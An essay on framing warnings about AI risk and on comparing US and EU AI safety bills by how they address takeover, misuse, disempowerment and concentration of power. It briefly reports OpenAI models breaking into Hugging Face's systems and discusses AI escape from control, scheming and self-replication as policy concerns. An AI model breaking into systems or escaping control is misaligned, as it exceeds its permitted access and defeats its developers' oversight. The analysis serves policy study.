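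But the main argument about losing control of AI doesn't depend on AI being conscious. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) bases it on AI systems having harmful goals and the competence to achieve them. Learning that AI has no feelings isn't a reason to doubt that AI systems could have either. A chess program can beat its opponent without wanting anything in the human sense. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so whether or not they were conscious.

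Even if the statement is true, it may mislead people into thinking that something unconscious can't escape human control. It does correct the picture some people have of a machine that becomes conscious and resents its makers. FrameWorks designed its advice for conversations about bias and warns that the statement could make AI seem more objective than it is.

A better version would be: "AI doesn't have to be conscious to do things its makers never intended. People build it, and we can require them to test it first." This still reminds people that they can do something, without suggesting that takeover is impossible. FrameWorks or others could test it against the original by asking readers of each version why an AI might or might not escape control.

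### Fear and efficacy

Kendall-Taylor's emphasis on what people can do fits a large body of research on health warnings. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who hear a warning judge both the threat and their ability to deal with it. Frightened people tend to deal with the danger if they believe that the recommended response works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Otherwise, they may try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

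In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals. On average, frightening messages modestly shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction. They worked better when they also told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help, and the researchers found no conditions under which they reliably backfired. These results count against the idea that reminders of death make most people stop listening, and they support telling people what they can do.

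Research on climate change messages has had more mixed results. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported in 2009 that dramatic images of climate change caught people's attention but tended to make them feel helpless. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a test of 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One of these, a gloomy message, did the most to get people to share information on social media, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

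Health research applies only partly to AI. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk whatever other smokers do, but few people can do much alone to lower their risk from an AI takeover, because the responses are mostly political and depend on many people acting together. A warning about AI therefore has to persuade people that a group can succeed and that their own contribution is worth making.

Climate change is a closer comparison, since it requires collective action against a danger that many people consider distant. But scientists can measure warming and agree that cutting emissions limits it, while AI experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and which measures would prevent it. The advice to combine a threat with a workable response probably applies to AI too, but the size of the effect may be quite different. Campaigners may also be tempted to exaggerate how well a remedy works,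 which would increase people's confidence but make their beliefs less accurate.

### Rewriting a two-outcome warning

In a March 2020 experiment reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), 1,936 American adults read a hopeful sentence about AI, a sentence about its dangers, both, or neither. On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, the average was 2.59 for people who read only the hopeful sentence, 2.41 for those who read only about dangers, 2.55 for those who read both, and 2.50 for those who read neither. Only the difference between the hopeful sentence alone and the danger sentence alone was statistically significant.

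Combined and shortened, the two sentences make a typical two-outcome warning:

> AI could solve many of the world's problems, or it could spell the end of humanity.

This gives no date or probability and doesn't suggest anything to do. A fuller version might be:

> AI could make most people healthier and richer. It could also put many people out of work, help criminals shut down hospitals, give a small group lasting power over everyone else, or escape human control. Nobody knows how likely each of these is. In a 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Governments could catch some dangers early by testing the most powerful systems before release and making companies report serious incidents. You can ask your representative to support both.

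The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the text keeps their death toll, date and condition so that nobody mistakes 5% for the chance of extinction. The text uses "could" and "some" because nobody knows how many dangers testing would catch. Its two requests are for specific measures because Engagious found that these appealed to people who distrusted regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also found that most of the 1,007 likely voters polled in June preferred measures for safe deployment to a ban or no rules. The institute is an advocacy group, so an independent poll would be a useful check.

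A writer with different beliefs could use the same structure. Soares, who considers extinction far more likely than the panel does, could give his own estimate alongside the panel's and ask for a treaty against superintelligence. Readers would still learn which estimate was his, what other experts think and what he wants them to do.

The new version is about six times as long as the old one, too long for a headline or placard. A short form could be "AI could make us richer, take our jobs or escape our control. Test it before release." This short form leaves out the probabilities, so the article or speech that follows has to include them.

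The longer warning may also frighten people less. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement increased support for intervention less than their pessimistic one, and AI Impacts' participants became less worried when they saw counterarguments. A campaigner who only wants to alarm people might therefore prefer the original, but someone who wants people to judge the risk accurately should accept alarming them somewhat less, especially if the request at the end makes them more likely to act.

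Researchers could test whether it does by randomly assigning people to read the original, the full rewrite, the rewrite without its last two sentences, or nothing. They could then ask participants how likely each outcome is, count how many contact their representative, and repeat the question two months later. Detecting a difference in real actions would require a large sample. If about 3% of people act after one message, as in Battiston and colleagues' study, and 4% after another, researchers would need roughly 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

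## Writing and judging laws

Campaigners who ask people to contact their representatives hope the representatives will act. Researchers know much less about how messages affect lawmakers than about how they affect the public, partly because lawmakers are few and have little time for surveys.

### What moves legislators

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested which emails about AI get legislators' attention. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest had only background on the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition software. The researchers recorded who clicked on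 a story or fact sheet, and who registered for or attended a webinar.

According to an account on The Living Library, emails that told a story got 30% more engagement from legislators' offices than emails with only background information, and emails with expert information did about as well. The increase is relative, so if 10 offices in 100 would have responded to the background email, 13 would respond to a story. This is strong evidence that a story can get a legislator's attention even on a technical subject. But a click takes an aide a second and doesn't commit anyone to a vote, and neither story was about paradise or extinction.

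Other research is observational. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* found that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection rules for AI. The researcher Heonuk Ha, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, found that Democrats in Congress were also more active and more positive in promoting AI. A party can evidently support both, which fits poorly with the idea that policymakers must choose between safety and innovation. *Looking through a policy window* found that advocates of AI ethics had won a lot of attention in federal policy, but mostly as an addition to a traditional agenda of economic and geopolitical goals.

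Frames may also reach legislators indirectly. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to national politicians and to local constituents, especially politically engaged partisans. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff study how AI became a partisan issue in state legislatures after at first seeming bipartisan. If a party leader adopts a frame, members may follow the leader whether or not the frame persuades them, and an experiment with emails would not detect that effect.

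No experiment has shown that describing AI's future as a choice between two outcomes changes how a legislator votes on an AI bill. Congress has also held few such votes to study. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Such an experiment is possible. Before a 2008 budget vote in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen state legislators the results of a poll of their districts, and those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion. Researchers could likewise randomly assign legislators to receive different descriptions of the same AI bill. But with a few hundred legislators and strong party pressure, they would probably detect only a large effect.

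### Safety, innovation and the race

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that worried about overregulation and actively opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced AI.

The Trump administration, which had treated safety as an obstacle to innovation, then changed its position and began imposing safety checks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December the administration was in effect approving advanced models before release. A White House body called the SI Force had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

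Supporters of new legislation often deny that there is a trade-off between safety and speed. In endorsements collected by Capitol Releases, the Alliance for a Better Future praises the FRONTIER Act for protecting Americans while preserving the country's lead in AI, and Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom writes that the bill shows "we can move fast and still get this right." They may be right about that bill, but the size of the trade-off depends on the provision. Reporting an incident takes some staff time, a two-month test can delay a product by two months, and a ban prevents whatever the banned system would have achieved.

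Competition is a more serious objection, especially between countries. A company that spends months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a national law can make both run the same tests, so competition between companies is a reason to pass one. Competition between countries is harder to deal with because Congress can't bind a laboratory in Beijing. If American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the United States gives up the benefits and may face the danger anyway, with less influence over how anyone manages it.

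But the existence of a rival doesn't settle what a country should do. Suppose two countries each choose to race or to pace their development. The table gives one country's payoffs, in invented units:

| | Rival paces itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country paces itself | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | r | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival paces itself, pacing is the better choice when:

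4p > rp + (1 − p), so (5 − r)p > 1

Here r is the value of racing alone. If the winner gets a superintelligence that obeys it, r might be 5, and racing is better however trustworthy the rival is. If the winner would probably lose control of what it built, r might be 3, and pacing is better if p is above 50%. So anyone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence has little reason to build it first, and a strong reason to want inspections that make it easier to trust a rival.

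The example offers only a choice between stopping and racing, but governments have more options. A country could slow AI that improves itself while speeding up medical uses, or pass limits that take effect only when its rivals accept similar ones. Talk of a race makes these options easy to overlook. It can also hide what a policy is for. Export controls on chips, for example, can help a country win a race or give it time to slow down.

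### How to test a bill

A table can show what a bill would do about each outcome. Each outcome has a row, and four columns cover the bill's duties (what someone has to do), triggers (what brings a provision into effect), powers (what the government may do) and deadlines (when all this starts). Each cell lists the provisions that apply to that outcome, so that others can check the entry.

Only provisions with legal force count when judging a bill. The findings in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data center construction quote Elon Musk on robots replacing all jobs and on "summoning the demon" (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). Findings explain why Congress should act, but they don't provide money for laid-off workers or require inspections of AI models.

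The triggers in an AI law, meaning the conditions under which it applies, deserve the closest reading. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A model that put a million people out of work would cost them far more than $1 billion in wages but would not trigger the provision. Neither would a model that helped a president seize power, unless the plot involved one of the three causes.

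#### The SAFE AI Act draft

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three serious federal proposals. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including company staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development.

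| Outcome | Duties | Triggers | Powers | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes: tests, human oversight | Yes: use inside the company counts | Yes: block, halt, limit growth | Partly: emergency halts start early, most else after 18 months |
| Misuse | Yes: tests | Partly: can't recall models people have already downloaded | Yes: block, halt | Partly: as above |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly: oversight, but only of AI development | – | Partly: slower growth gives society more time | Partly: after 18 months |
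| Concentration of power | Partly: evaluators might find hidden loyalties | – | Partly: can block a model, but gives the executive branch more power | Partly: as for takeover |
| Mixed outcome | – | – | – | – |

The limit on growth is an alternative to stopping or racing, because officials could set it at any level. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use its powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help a hospital hacked by an AI agent that no one had told to attack it, but if someone had ordered the hack, the hospital might need a different law.

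The commerce secretary serves the president, who could use the power to block models to punish a critic or favor a friend. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise due process. For this row of the table, the most important question is whether a court could quickly overturn a bad decision.

Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, most of it would apply from July 2028. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Mythos Preview was still ten months from release.

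The two other proposals are narrower in some respects. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations to check models.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligent AI on 3 September before releasing the full text, and the ban's level of support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they promised to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", a phrase that combines the risk of concentrated power with the risk of AI takeover.

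*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

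The first definition is much broader than that of Bensinger and colleagues, who require a superintelligence to substantially surpass humans in all capacities. The first definition doesn't specify how many domains count as a broad range, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Commercial models already match people at many cognitive tasks, so a company could reasonably ask whether its existing product is illegal. A court could more easily apply a definition that named the tests, the people to compare with and the body that decides.

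Read broadly, though, the ban would affect more outcomes than its title suggests. Systems that match people across most cognitive work are the most likely to replace workers and, according to Kulveit and colleagues, to make governments less dependent on citizens. Banning them would therefore delay gradual disempowerment and some job losses as well as takeover. Grouping these outcomes together does little harm here, because the ban addresses a cause they share. It would still leave out harms from weaker AI, and a narrow reading of "broad range" would remove most of its effect on disempowerment and job losses.

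The ban's effect on concentration of power depends on who has to obey it. Under the summary, no "person or entity" may build superintelligence. If that phrase includes the armed forces, the ban would also stop a president from building it. If it doesn't, the government could become the only lawful owner of superintelligence.

#### New York's RAISE Act

From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to mass death or injury, or at least $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

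The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. A state official who reads an alarming report can investigate and seek a fine, up to $1 million for a first violation, but has no power under the law to stop a dangerous model. The law therefore addresses misuse and takeover only partly, and barely addresses the other harms.

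Its main benefit may be information. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, which are plans that developers write and publish. The reports could show legislators which stronger rules they need. That information is worth having as long as the first serious incident isn't a catastrophe.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI law began with products and their uses, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models later. This partly explains why the law covers so many outcomes.

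For the most capable general-purpose models, developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model normally falls into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The introductory recitals mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting or withdrawing a model, or by fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This could be a serious gap if a takeover could begin inside a company, a case the SAFE draft explicitly covers.

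Other parts of the Act cover everyday uses of AI. They ban some kinds of social scoring and require human oversight of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and the courts. Employers must tell workers before using high-risk AI on them. A bank therefore needs someone who can overrule its credit software. This is a small safeguard against gradual disempowerment, though the bank may still replace its other staff with AI. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, so the deadline column matters here too.

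The Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an automated army loyal to one leader.

#### The four compared

The marks for the ban are based on its sponsors' summary. The marks for the SAFE draft are based on its sponsors' release and on the account by Hashim and colleagues. Changes in wording could alter either column. The last row is there because a bill can also prevent or delay good outcomes.

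| Outcome | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act draft | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Misuse | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly | Partly | – | Partly |
| Concentration of power | Partly | Partly | – | Partly |
| Mixed outcome: uneven economic effects | Partly, if read broadly | – | – | Partly: bias and notice to workers |
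| Broad benefit: possible loss or delay | Large | Moderate | Small | Moderate |

Counting the marks would be a poor way to choose a law. The ban has a mark in every row, but it might prevent the most benefits. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should accept that loss, while someone who expects AI to progress slowly would be giving up those benefits for protection against a distant danger. RAISE has the most dashes and is probably the easiest of the four to comply with.

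### Does one law have to cover everything?

A law on dangerous AI models can leave wages to labor law, and narrow laws are easier to draft and pass. Bullock calls the Great American AI Act, a draft from earlier in 2026, the best federal safety framework proposed up to then, but judges it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. The safety framework lost at least one likely supporter because the draft combined it with that override.

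A narrow law can also attract people who fear different things. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders that warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed it. They asked for binding standards, independent audits and respect for stronger state laws, and a person can want all three without expecting extinction.

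The reply depends on whether the other laws exist. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists separate bills on subjects such as fraud by digital impersonation, but a bill has no legal effect unless Congress passes it.

Federal law already requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The Great American AI Act would also require disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI bill includes a section on reporting AI's effects on jobs. Such reports would help officials see who is losing out, but replacing lost income would take changes to taxes, unemployment insurance or retraining.

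Competition law can stop an AI company from monopolizing a market, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and in August 2024 it won a ruling that Google had broken the law. Competition law also isn't designed to stop a company from gaining great influence over a government without monopolizing any market, or a head of state from using AI to seize power.

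Election law is closer to that problem. Semafor's *Senate Democrat’s new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* describes two bills by Senator Schiff. One would require labels on some posts by influencers paid by political committees, and the other would ban fraudulent AI likenesses of candidates. The bills would protect voters from some kinds of deception, but they wouldn't stop a leader from using machines to enforce a different election result. To prevent that, a legislature would need rules for military and police AI, such as requiring systems to refuse unlawful orders, and inspectors who don't answer to the leader.

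Other laws can fill the gaps only if a new bill leaves them in place. The Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. For a bill with that clause, the table needs another column listing the protections the bill would remove. None of the three newer federal proposals overrides stronger state laws.

There is no obvious law for gradual disempowerment. European data protection law gives people some rights against important decisions made entirely by software, but it can't keep a government dependent on its citizens. Legislators could at least have someone monitor the problem. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (text on congress.wiki) calls for a plan that matches regulatory responses to the risks found in testing, including weaponization, self-replication and scheming. A similar plan could track the share of public revenue that comes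 from wages and how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them.
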